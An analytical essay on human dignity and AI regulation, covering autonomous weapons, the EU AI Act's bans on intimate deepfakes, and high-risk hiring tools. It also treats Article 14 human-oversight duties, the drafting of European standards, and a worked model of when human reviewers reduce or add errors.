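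*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* identifies another problem with turning the premise into a rule. Supporters of a ban need a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with human dignity, but they have struggled to agree on one. The absence of a human pulling the trigger is not enough, even for Heyns, who asks for human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack but does not require it for every shot. A commander who sends a weapon into an area with no civilians has already made some of the important decisions.

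The German judgment suggests one possible design rule, although the case was not about war. The court gave weight to the attackers' ability to avert the force by changing course. By similar reasoning, a weapon that cannot recognise surrender is worse than one that can. An engineer could test whether a weapon can do this, but the rule would also count against many older weapons.

### Is dignity too vague to be law?

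Critics often say that "dignity" means whatever the speaker wants. A survey of the US Supreme Court's use of the word, which Huq cites, found five senses, among them equality, personal integrity and the status of institutions. The legal scholar Christopher McCrudden compared courts in several countries and found that they agreed at minimum that every human being has an intrinsic worth that others, including the state, should respect. Beyond that, judges disagreed about what dignity requires, and McCrudden concluded that the word often gives them more discretion.

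Some writers understand dignity as empowerment, which protects a person's own choices. Others understand it as a constraint, which limits what people may choose even for themselves. These views can lead to opposite results. Sharkey gives the example of euthanasia, which some people defend as an expression of human dignity and others reject as an affront to it. Similarly, if a job applicant prefers an automated decision because past interviewers were prejudiced, dignity as empowerment supports that choice, while dignity as constraint might still require a human to decide.

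Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, sees some value in dignity's openness, which has allowed fierce political opponents to agree on a common text since 1948 and lets the law respond to technologies that earlier drafters did not foresee. Zhao and Ren (2025), in *The Alignment of Values*, make a related reply to the complaint that law needs certainty. They see dignity as a useful guiding principle that prompts people to ask how technology affects our understanding of humanity and where human authority should end.

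These replies work well for a constitution, because a court can apply an open principle to one set of facts after hearing both sides, as the German court did. They do not help an engineer who has to decide quickly whether a product is lawful. If the law said only "respect dignity", the vendor of a hiring tool could claim compliance but could not prove it. A legislature that wants to bind designers therefore has to interpret the principle first and write its interpretation into the law.

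### From a principle to a list of banned practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains such rules. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm. It also bans harmful social scoring, the untargeted collection of face images to build recognition databases, and the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few listed purposes.

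The Act's preamble links these bans to dignity, among other values, and states that social scoring in particular may violate the right to dignity. One ban comes close to a right to human judgment. It prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but allows AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

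Two further bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that also postponed the high-risk rules, added them in response to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images. One ban covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law provides a defence, such as for investigators.

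The new rules cover general image tools that can produce such images on request, which a simpler ban on apps built for this purpose would have missed. A provider may not market a system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design and the system lacks reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them reliably. The provider must also be able to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

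A developer cannot lawfully sell a photo editor in the EU without adequate safeguards if a user can upload a photo of a colleague, type a request to remove the clothes and regularly get a realistic result. This applies even if the developer intends the editor for holiday pictures. The sale is lawful if a filter blocks nearly all such requests and the developer closes loopholes as people find them. The rule does not apply if the user would first have to make significant technical changes to the system.

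Users have narrower duties. A company that uses the editor breaks the rule only if it sets out to make the forbidden images, even if the editor has no safeguards. Someone who makes them privately is not a "deployer" under the Act, so that person's conduct is a matter for other laws, including criminal law.

The EU regulation's preamble gives examples of suitable safeguards. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and outputs, and provide a way to report abuse. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The standard will therefore rise as filters improve. An app meant to produce intimate images of real people must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

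Dignity appears in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble that explain a law's purpose, but not in the bans themselves. Recital 11 lists human dignity among the rights of victims that these systems endanger, and describes systems that produce child abuse material as a grave risk to it. Recital 14 cites Article 1 of the Charter, on human dignity, among the rights that justify limiting free expression and the freedom to run a business. Neither recital relies on dignity alone, since they also mention privacy, equality and the rights of the child. The bans use terms that an authority can check, such as an identifiable person, explicit consent and reproducible results.

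The two bans also treat consent differently. An adult's consent makes an intimate image of them lawful, which fits dignity as empowerment, while a child's consent makes no difference, which fits dignity as constraint. Legislators could choose a rule for each case without deciding which theory of dignity is correct.

The safeguard rule, however, protects dignity less strictly than the court did in the hijacking case, where it refused to let a good overall result excuse the treatment of a few people. A developer who has done what is reasonable complies with the rule even if the system still produces an occasional forbidden image, but the person in that image has suffered the same violation as any other victim. Requiring perfection would probably rule out most general image generators, so some compromise of this kind seems unavoidable once dignity becomes a standard for products.

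### Training a model to respect dignity

Zhao and Ren want developers to go further and build constraints that preserve human dignity into AI systems themselves, along with methods for assessing more advanced systems. They describe a general test of whether a model is aligned with a value such as fairness or harmlessness. An evaluator gives the model and a human the same input, scores both responses on that value and compares the scores. In simplified form, the model passes if |s(m) − s(h)| < ε, where s(m) and s(h) are the scores of the model's and the human's responses and ε is the limit the evaluator sets on the difference.

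The formula is only as reliable as the scores it uses. Raters can agree fairly well on whether a picture shows a naked person, but they will often disagree about whether a rejection letter was degrading. The test also takes human behaviour as its benchmark, so if recruiters routinely humiliate applicants, a model that does the same will pass. An average over thousands of responses can also hide a few terrible ones, and dignity is supposed to protect the people who receive those.

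Developers can improve a model's score in several ways. They can correct its outputs or give it instructions without retraining it, although Zhao and Ren consider such methods inefficient. They can train it on examples of good responses, or have people rank its responses and reward it for the kind they prefer. Zhao and Ren are most hopeful about a newer approach, in which a model interacts freely in a simulated society and learns values from the feedback. This might teach it about situations that no rule-writer has listed. However, outsiders would find it harder to check what the model has learned, and the simulation's designers would still have to decide which behaviour earns approval.

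The refusal training suggested in the preamble to the new bans is much more modest. It targets one kind of output, and testers can try to get round the model's refusals and measure how often they succeed. This gives a regulator something to enforce, but it leaves out everything about dignity that the legislature has not yet put into words.

Neither approach can supply a human decision-maker. Developers can train a model to be polite, to listen to an applicant's explanation or to decline to issue a final rejection. But the employer has to appoint somebody to take responsibility for the decision, and give that person the time and authority to disagree with the software.

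## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems?

Under the EU's AI Act, an employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool will have to assign competent people to oversee it, and the company that sells the tool will have to build it so that they can.

### Which systems are high-risk, and why

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of the use its provider intends for it. The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a product EU law already regulates, such as a lift, if an independent body must assess that product. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would probably count. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation excludes functions that serve convenience or efficiency unless their failure would endanger health and safety, so software that only shortens waiting times would not count.

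The other route is a list of uses in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), recruitment is included because it is the main way into the labour market. A rejection can affect a person's career and livelihood, and recruiters know far more about the process than applicants do.

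Under this second route, classification starts from the system's intended purpose. The European Commission therefore holds that a recruiter's presence does not take the ranking tool out of the high-risk category, because putting a person in charge doesn't change what the tool is for. If human review were enough to exempt a tool, a vendor could escape the duty to make review effective by supplying ineffective review.

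The exemption for narrow tasks, preparatory tasks and improvements to finished work also covers software that looks for patterns in past decisions. The European Commission counts writing a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications as a narrow task. Software that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk because it affects who can get the job. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption, so software that looks for inconsistencies in recruiters' decisions loses it if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A vendor can't avoid the rules by splitting a ranking tool into small modules that each seem harmless, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system.

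General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. In the European Commission's view, a company that markets its chatbot for hiring cannot avoid the requirements for high-risk systems by writing "not for recruitment" in its terms of service. If the company has clearly and consistently excluded such uses, an employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway may itself become the provider, with all of a provider's duties, which many employers probably do not expect.

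The provider first decides whether its system is high-risk, and a market surveillance authority can challenge that decision. The Commission's guidelines are meant to make these decisions more consistent, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). As of early December, it does not appear to have done so.

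### What the vendor has to build

Article 14 begins by requiring that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. A hiring system would not meet this requirement if the vendor's own engineers could examine its rankings only after the hiring round had ended.

Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The vendor has to consider both proper use and foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter ranking office managers with a tool tuned for warehouse jobs. The paragraph particularly covers risks that remain after the vendor has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so oversight is a backstop. A vendor that knows its training data are skewed against women has to deal with the data and cannot leave recruiters to notice the effects.

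Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The hiring vendor might program a warning that appears when a career break has lowered a score, and might tell employers to have a second recruiter read a sample of rejected applications. The text on the European Commission's page allows "either one or both" kinds of measure, so vendors can pass some of the work to their customers, but not all of it, because the tool's design must still make oversight possible.

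The fourth paragraph lists five things the overseers must be able to do. The features and practices in this table are examples of how a vendor and an employer might respond, and the Act does not prescribe them.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the vendor might build | What the employer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly | A display of shortlisting rates for men and women, with an alert for sudden changes | Train recruiters on known weaknesses and have someone check the display |
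| Stay aware of automation bias | A step that asks for the recruiter's own opinion before it shows the score | Leave enough time to read applications |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note on what a score of 71 measures and which facts moved it | Check that recruiters can explain a score in their own words |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | A way to reorder the list and bring back a rejected applicant | Let recruiters disagree without asking a manager |
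| Intervene or stop the system | A pause control that holds back unsent rejections | Decide who may use it and how hiring continues without the tool |

Some of these abilities require less than they seem to. Article 14 names automation bias but asks only for awareness of it, and a recruiter who has read a warning about it may still accept every score. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the article neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems, in particular that people trust an accurate system more and so become less likely to notice its failures. The post goes too far in saying that the article doesn't acknowledge these problems, but its criticism that the article doesn't seriously address them is fair.

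The power to override is stronger because the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation". A tool that let recruiters promote applicants but not restore rejected ones would therefore be hard to defend as compliant.

The stop function must halt the system in a "safe state", a phrase that fits a robot arm better than a ranking tool. If a recruiter stops the tool after it has processed 250 of 400 applications, the vendor must already have decided what happens to the rejections the tool has prepared and to the 150 people it has not scored. One reasonable answer would be to hold the rejections and send all 400 applications to a person.

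The vendor also has to explain all this to the employer, which would struggle to oversee the tool without clear instructions. Article 13, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the instructions for use to state the tool's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that create risks, the oversight measures and, when appropriate, how well the tool performs for particular groups.

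### Two people for a face match

The first four paragraphs do not require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Under them, a hiring tool could send rejections by itself if people could effectively oversee it, although data-protection law might forbid this. The fifth paragraph does require a human in the loop for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people by comparing a face or another physical trait with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement.

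Suppose a stadium may lawfully use a remote biometric identification system to find banned fans, and the system matches a man at the gate to a name on its list. Staff may not turn him away because of that match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A supervisor who merely countersigns a colleague's decision would probably not count as one of the two. Article 12, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, also requires the system's records to identify the people who verified the match.

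The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police officer at a busy station, for example, may have no second trained colleague nearby. But a wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake does the most harm. Under a separate rule in Article 26, police who search recorded footage for a person still may not use the system's output as the sole basis for a decision with adverse legal effects.

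### What the employer has to do

Article 26 covers deployers. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If the employer controls the tool's input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. An employer that gives the tool a 2015 description of a job that has since changed may be in breach.

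The employer must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that the tool may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the vendor or distributor and the authority without undue delay. The employer must report "serious incidents" immediately. Besides deaths and injuries, the definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights that result directly or indirectly from a malfunction. Unlawful discrimination against women in a shortlist could therefore be a serious incident, even without a physical breakdown.

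The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool on them, even if the tool only assists a recruiter's decision. Before using a high-risk system on its existing staff, it must inform them and their representatives. The employer must keep the tool's logs for at least six months, which matters mainly when someone later has to establish who was at fault.

The article sets no limit on how many applications one recruiter may oversee. A recruiter with four hours to review 400 applications has 36 seconds for each. "Necessary support" might well include enough time, but the article also preserves the employer's freedom to organise its own resources. A labour inspector could reasonably find 36 seconds inadequate, and the employer could reasonably reply that it could not have known the limit.

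The 2026 regulation did not change these oversight duties, but it weakened a related one. Providers and deployers of all AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must only take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee any particular level. The change may matter little for high-risk systems, since their overseers will still need the necessary training once Article 26 applies.

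### Impact assessments for public bodies, banks and insurers

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A city council would therefore have to assess a hiring tool, but an ordinary private employer such as a supermarket would not.

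The council must describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups the tool is likely to affect and the specific harms they face, such as older applicants losing interviews because the tool prefers recent qualifications. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The European Commission's *Article 27* page adds that the council must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. Under the 2026 regulation, the council can include or refer to parts of the data-protection assessment it has already made, which saves work but may encourage copying.

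The distinction between the council and the supermarket has some legal basis, since fundamental rights mainly bind public authorities, but the harm to a rejected applicant is the same. National legislatures may be able to extend the protection. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for deployers and that national authorities can demand more scrutiny, whereas providers' duties are fully harmonised so that AI products can circulate freely. The Act also expressly allows national laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.

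### The applicant's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

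An applicant might learn that the tool ranked her 64th out of 400, that the recruiter read only the first 20 applications, and that a missing licence lowered her score the most. She would not necessarily see the code or the other applicants' scores. The consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation be good enough to let people challenge the decision. Telling her only that "software assisted our recruiters" would not meet that standard.

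According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, the Article 86 right does not cover critical infrastructure, EU or national law can restrict it, and it does not apply where EU law already provides such a right. An opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that this last exception will limit the right's practical effect, because the GDPR already gives people a similar right. But the GDPR's rules cover only decisions that are fully automated. An employer that has a recruiter sign every rejection may fall outside those rules, and Article 86 would still apply. Hiring tools are usually used this way, so the new right may be more useful than the article suggests.

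It is less clear whether applicants can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The 2026 regulation postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since August. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An employer could argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk before December 2027, so there is nothing to explain. The regulation also postponed the duty to tell applicants about the tool, so even if the right exists, many of them will not know they can use it.

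### Fines

Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fine for breaking most provider and deployer duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a vendor with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For one with €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million. The 2026 regulation applies the lower amount instead to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to meet the EU's definition of small and medium-sized. If the second vendor is one of these, its maximum is €3 million.

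These fines do not apply to breaches of Articles 27 and 86. Member states must still set penalties for every infringement of the Act, but they have more freedom over the amount. A council that skips its impact assessment, or an employer that refuses to explain a rejection, could face quite different consequences in different countries.

### What "effectively" leaves open

The Act defines dozens of terms, including "serious incident" and "sandbox plan", but not "human oversight" or "effectively". Suppose a hiring tool wrongly ranks 100 good applicants near the bottom in one year, and trained recruiters using every control the vendor built correct 15 of those rankings. The vendor can argue that the oversight was effective because the recruiters were able to question and reverse every ranking, while a critic can argue that it was not, because they missed 85 of the 100 mistakes.

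Article 14 supports both the vendor and the critic. Paragraph 4 describes what overseers "are enabled" to do, which favours the vendor. Paragraph 2 sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks, which favours the critic. The critic probably has the better reading, because the word "effectively" would add very little if the controls only had to exist. But even on that reading, nobody can say whether the recruiters should have caught 30 mistakes or 90. The vendor can also point to the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", which qualifies the whole list of abilities in paragraph 4.

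Leaving the word open has advantages. A fixed catch rate would make little sense for both a hiring tool and a system that controls a water supply, and vendors would design only to meet it. The uncertainty burdens authorities as well as vendors, because an authority would have to defend its interpretation in court. A draft European standard on oversight is meant to supply some of the detail. The Commission is also due to issue guidelines on the requirements, separate from those on classification.

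### The postponement

Under the amending regulation, the requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

The European Union's stated reason is that the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities were all late. Without a standard, each vendor would have had to work out what Article 14 requires, which is hardest for small companies. National authorities might also have disagreed about the same tool, and a vendor could have redesigned its product twice, first to fit its own reading of the law and then to fit the standard.

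These are good reasons to delay a duty as vague as "effective" oversight. They are weaker reasons to delay the power to override a ranking or stop the tool, because a vendor can build a pause control without waiting for a standards committee. The legislature could have kept the earlier date for those functions and postponed the rest. Instead, people who apply for jobs during the extra sixteen months must rely on discrimination and data-protection law, which does not specify how the vendor should build the tool. The delay also favors companies that did nothing over those that prepared on time.

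The exemption for systems already on the market makes this worse. A high-risk system that is on the market before the starting date comes under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Act's preamble, the exemption covers a system's type and model, not just the copies already sold. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool to new customers in 2030 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stays the same.

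The exemption may not last long for much AI software, since vendors often replace the underlying models and a new model could well be a significant change. But the rule gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid large improvements, including a better review screen, because a big enough redesign would make all the duties apply. Neither the article nor the preamble defines how big a change must be to count as significant.

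Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A tool made for city councils will therefore need working oversight by then, while a supermarket could still be using an unchanged tool from 2027 without such oversight.

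## How can the duty be turned into something that can be built and tested?

The word "effectively" is too vague for an engineer to build a review screen from, so someone has to translate it into functions, response times and test results. In the EU, this is mainly the job of CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies.

### How a private document gains legal effect

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025 to fit the final AI Act. The request covers ten subjects, including human oversight. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and Commission officials attend its meetings as non-voting observers. Each draft goes to public comment, called the enquiry, and then normally to a formal vote of the national bodies.

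A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no legal effect until the European Commission reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows the standard then has the presumption of conformity. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof. For example, an authority that doubts a hiring tool must show that the tool breaks the law.

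The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the cited standard covers, according to the European Commission's request. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the Act. If a standard covered the stop function but not automation bias, the vendor would still have to prove that it had dealt with automation bias. The European Parliament and member states can also object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

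The first AI Act standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in late July, and Digital Policy Alert reports that the citation followed on 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work. It gives no such presumption for Article 14, so a vendor with certified management procedures could still sell a tool that nobody can oversee.

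The European Commission reviews standards against a checklist, which it described in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. A standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and it should avoid interpreting the law. Its requirements should also concern the product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources. This last criterion suits a stop button better than it suits human oversight, because a recruiter's ability to catch a bad ranking depends on training and time as well as on the screen's design.

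### The late drafts

The standards committee JTC 21 has existed since June 2021. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all its drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. That October the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, the draft would skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would go into the next version of the standard. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

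The text on human oversight was originally in the same draft as logging and transparency. According to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from Serbia's standards institute, it still shared a document with transparency in March 2026. Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3:2026. The German standards body DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

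No final version of the oversight standard appears to have come out by early December, and the Commission will still have to review it. The quality-management standard took about eleven weeks to go from the announcement of its publication to its citation, so the oversight standard could be ready well before the high-risk duties start to apply to hiring tools in December 2027. But the legislature fixed that date without linking it to the standards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, so vendors will have to comply without the oversight standard if it is late again.

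### What the draft on human oversight covers

DIN sells the draft from €105.20 but publishes its table of contents for free. The table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows which subjects the draft covers and roughly how much space each one gets, but not what a provider must do under each heading or how strict the draft is. The hiring examples that follow illustrate what the headings could mean.

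The main part begins with risk management. One clause concerns the identification of risk scenarios and the next concerns the "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to prevent the harm. Oversight can work in real time only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm occurs.

Suppose a hiring tool prepares its rejections at 6 p.m. and sends them at midnight. The recruiter nominally has six hours to review them, but has no time in practice if everyone goes home at six. The vendor could fix this by holding the rejections until noon the next day. Some systems can't be fixed this way. The self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, and no amount of training would let an operator respond in that time.

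The draft has a separate clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so it covers cases where nobody can step in soon enough. The clause's heading doesn't specify what the provider must do in those cases. A strict rule might require the provider to slow the system down, or to add automatic safeguards and test them as thoroughly as the system itself. A lenient rule might require only a written explanation and a later review, which would exempt the fastest systems from the duty where mistakes are hardest to stop.

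The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories:

- **Retrospective review.** A manager might read a sample of last month's rejections.
- **Alert-triggered intervention.** The tool might hold back a rejection and call a recruiter when a low score rests on a missing document.
- **Continuous monitoring.** Someone might watch shortlisting rates throughout a hiring round, with the power to pause it.

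None of these headings describes a person approving every output before it takes effect. The draft comes closest in its clauses on remote biometric identification. One concerns using technical means to prevent unreviewed identification outputs. Another covers the reviewers' independence, which a system could support by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second.

Article 14 lets vendors leave some measures to their customers. The draft has clauses on when they may do this and on "limitations on residual risk", which suggests a limit on how much risk a vendor can pass on. If there is such a limit, a vendor could not sell a badly biased tool and rely on instructions telling recruiters to watch for bias.

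The draft also goes further than Article 14 on automation bias. The Act requires that overseers can remain aware of the bias, while the draft has one clause on awareness and another on testing. The draft probably describes the test only briefly, because both clauses and the start of the next subject fit on one page, whereas retrospective review gets about two pages.

The functions are easier to specify. The draft has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, although people often use "override" for all three. Suppose the tool scores an applicant at 41 and proposes a rejection. A recruiter who disregards the output decides as if it did not exist. A recruiter who overrides it replaces the proposed rejection with an invitation. A recruiter who reverses it undoes a rejection that has already been sent, which is possible only if the tool has kept the application and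 the job is still open. A tester could check reversal by sending a rejection to a dummy account and timing how long it takes to restore the applicant.

The last function is the transition to a safe state. A tester could stop the tool halfway through 400 applications and check that no rejection leaves the system.

### Testing the overseer as well as the button

A system can pass all of these tests even if the recruiter approves every ranking without reading it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) shows how common this gap is. It collects ways of verifying each of the Act's requirements from existing standards, audit manuals and research, and sorts them into controls, such as procedures and records, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Five of the seven methods for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human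 oversight are controls. These confirm, for example, that an operator can take over at any time and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs, but none measures whether the operator takes over when it matters.

Spain's AI supervisory agency has proposed such a measurement. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide from the country's pilot programme for AI companies, recommends a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that deliberately makes the system produce wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see who notices. In one of the guide's examples, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

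AESIA would allow the forced errors only in test environments because a false dose in real use could hurt somebody, and that is clearly right for insulin. In hiring, an employer could test recruiters without their knowledge by mixing invented applicants with real ones, and nobody would lose a job if a recruiter missed the error.

The Spanish guide also recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when they make many decisions. It does not particularly recommend a human on the loop, which it describes as intervention after the action, because the damage to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. The draft European standard appears more open to later review, so a vendor could follow it and still fall short of the Spanish agency's advice. Once the Commission cited the standard, however, the presumption of conformity would favour the vendor.

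There is also an international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, which DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists as "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems". Work on it began in August 2023, and the German enquiry closed in February 2026. It can help companies that sell in many countries organise oversight, but because it is guidance, a company can hardly fail to comply with it. It also gives no presumption of conformity unless it becomes a European standard and the Commission cites it. The Commission prefers to use international standards where they fit, but it has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality-management duty because that standard's concept of risk and overall aim differed from the Act's.

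### When a reviewer adds more errors than he or she removes

A forced-error test produces two numbers, because a reviewer can miss a wrong output or spoil a correct one. Let

- N be the number of decisions,
- e the share of the system's outputs that are wrong,
- d the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects, and
- f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

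Without review there are N·e errors. With review, the errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer created:

N · [e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f].

This is smaller than N·e only if

e·d > (1 − e)·f.

The left side is the share of decisions the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share the reviewer makes wrong. The table applies the formula to 1,000 decisions, with invented figures and six minutes of review per case. The hasty reviewer catches 40% of the errors and overturns 3% of the correct outputs, while the careful reviewer catches 60% and overturns 1%.

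| Situation | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty reviewer, 5% of outputs wrong | 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 58.5 | 100 |
| Careful reviewer, 5% wrong | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 | 100 |
| Careful reviewer, 1% wrong | 10 | 4 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 100 |
| Hasty reviewer, only 200 suspicious cases | 50 | 36 | 4.95 | 40.95 | 20 |

The hasty reviewer corrects 20 mistakes but still increases the total number of errors, because there are 950 correct outputs to spoil and only 50 wrong ones to fix. In the third row, the careful reviewer, who had cut errors by two fifths, increases them once the vendor improves the tool. Solving the inequality for e shows that review helps only when e > f/(d + f). That means an error rate above about 1.6% for the careful reviewer and above about 7% for the hasty one. So a review step that reduced errors when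 the employer bought the tool can increase them after an update.

The last row shows what happens if the tool flags 200 suspicious cases containing 35 of the 50 errors. In that group 17.5% of the outputs are wrong, so even the hasty reviewer does some good, in a fifth of the time. This is a strong argument for alert-triggered intervention, provided the alerts do find the errors, although no reviewer sees the 15 errors outside the group.

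Counting errors treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they seldom are. Let a be the harm from leaving a wrong output in place and b the harm from overturning a correct one. Review then reduces the total harm if e·d·a > (1 − e)·f·b. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are refusals of a welfare benefit, and refusing an eligible family does five times as much harm as paying an ineligible one. The hasty reviewer now cuts the harm from 250 units to 178.5, although the number of errors rises. If the 1,000 decisions are approvals, a and b swap values, and the same reviewer raises the harm from 50 units to 172.5. A benefits office with only this reviewer should have them check refusals but not approvals.

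Review also costs money. If each case takes t hours and an hour costs w, the benefit per case has to exceed t·w:

e·d·a − (1 − e)·f·b > t·w.

Six minutes of review at €40 an hour costs €4 per case. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the careful reviewer in the second row is worth paying for when a mistake costs more than about €195. A wrongly refused benefit easily costs more than that, but a wrongly refused parking permit may not. An employer with 5,000 applications a month would need 500 hours of review, or more than three full-time recruiters. At the 36 seconds per application in the earlier example, it would need only 50 hours, but d and f would probably change.

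### What could a pass mark be?

A test of human review has to measure both the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches (d) and the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns (f). A minimum catch rate alone, such as d ≥ 60%, is not enough, because a reviewer who overturns everything catches every error.

Requiring that review reduce the number of errors is better, but a vendor can meet that standard by making its product worse. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the hasty reviewer fails the test because errors rise from 50 to 58.5. If the vendor lets the tool's error rate double to 10%, the same reviewer passes because errors fall from 100 to 87.

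A sensible pass mark would require the person and the tool together to stay below a maximum error rate and to do no worse than the tool alone. A highly accurate tool, like the one in the third row of the table, might fail the second condition. The vendor could then send fewer, better-chosen cases to the reviewer rather than abolish review. Both conditions should hold separately for women, for men, and for other groups the tool may disadvantage.

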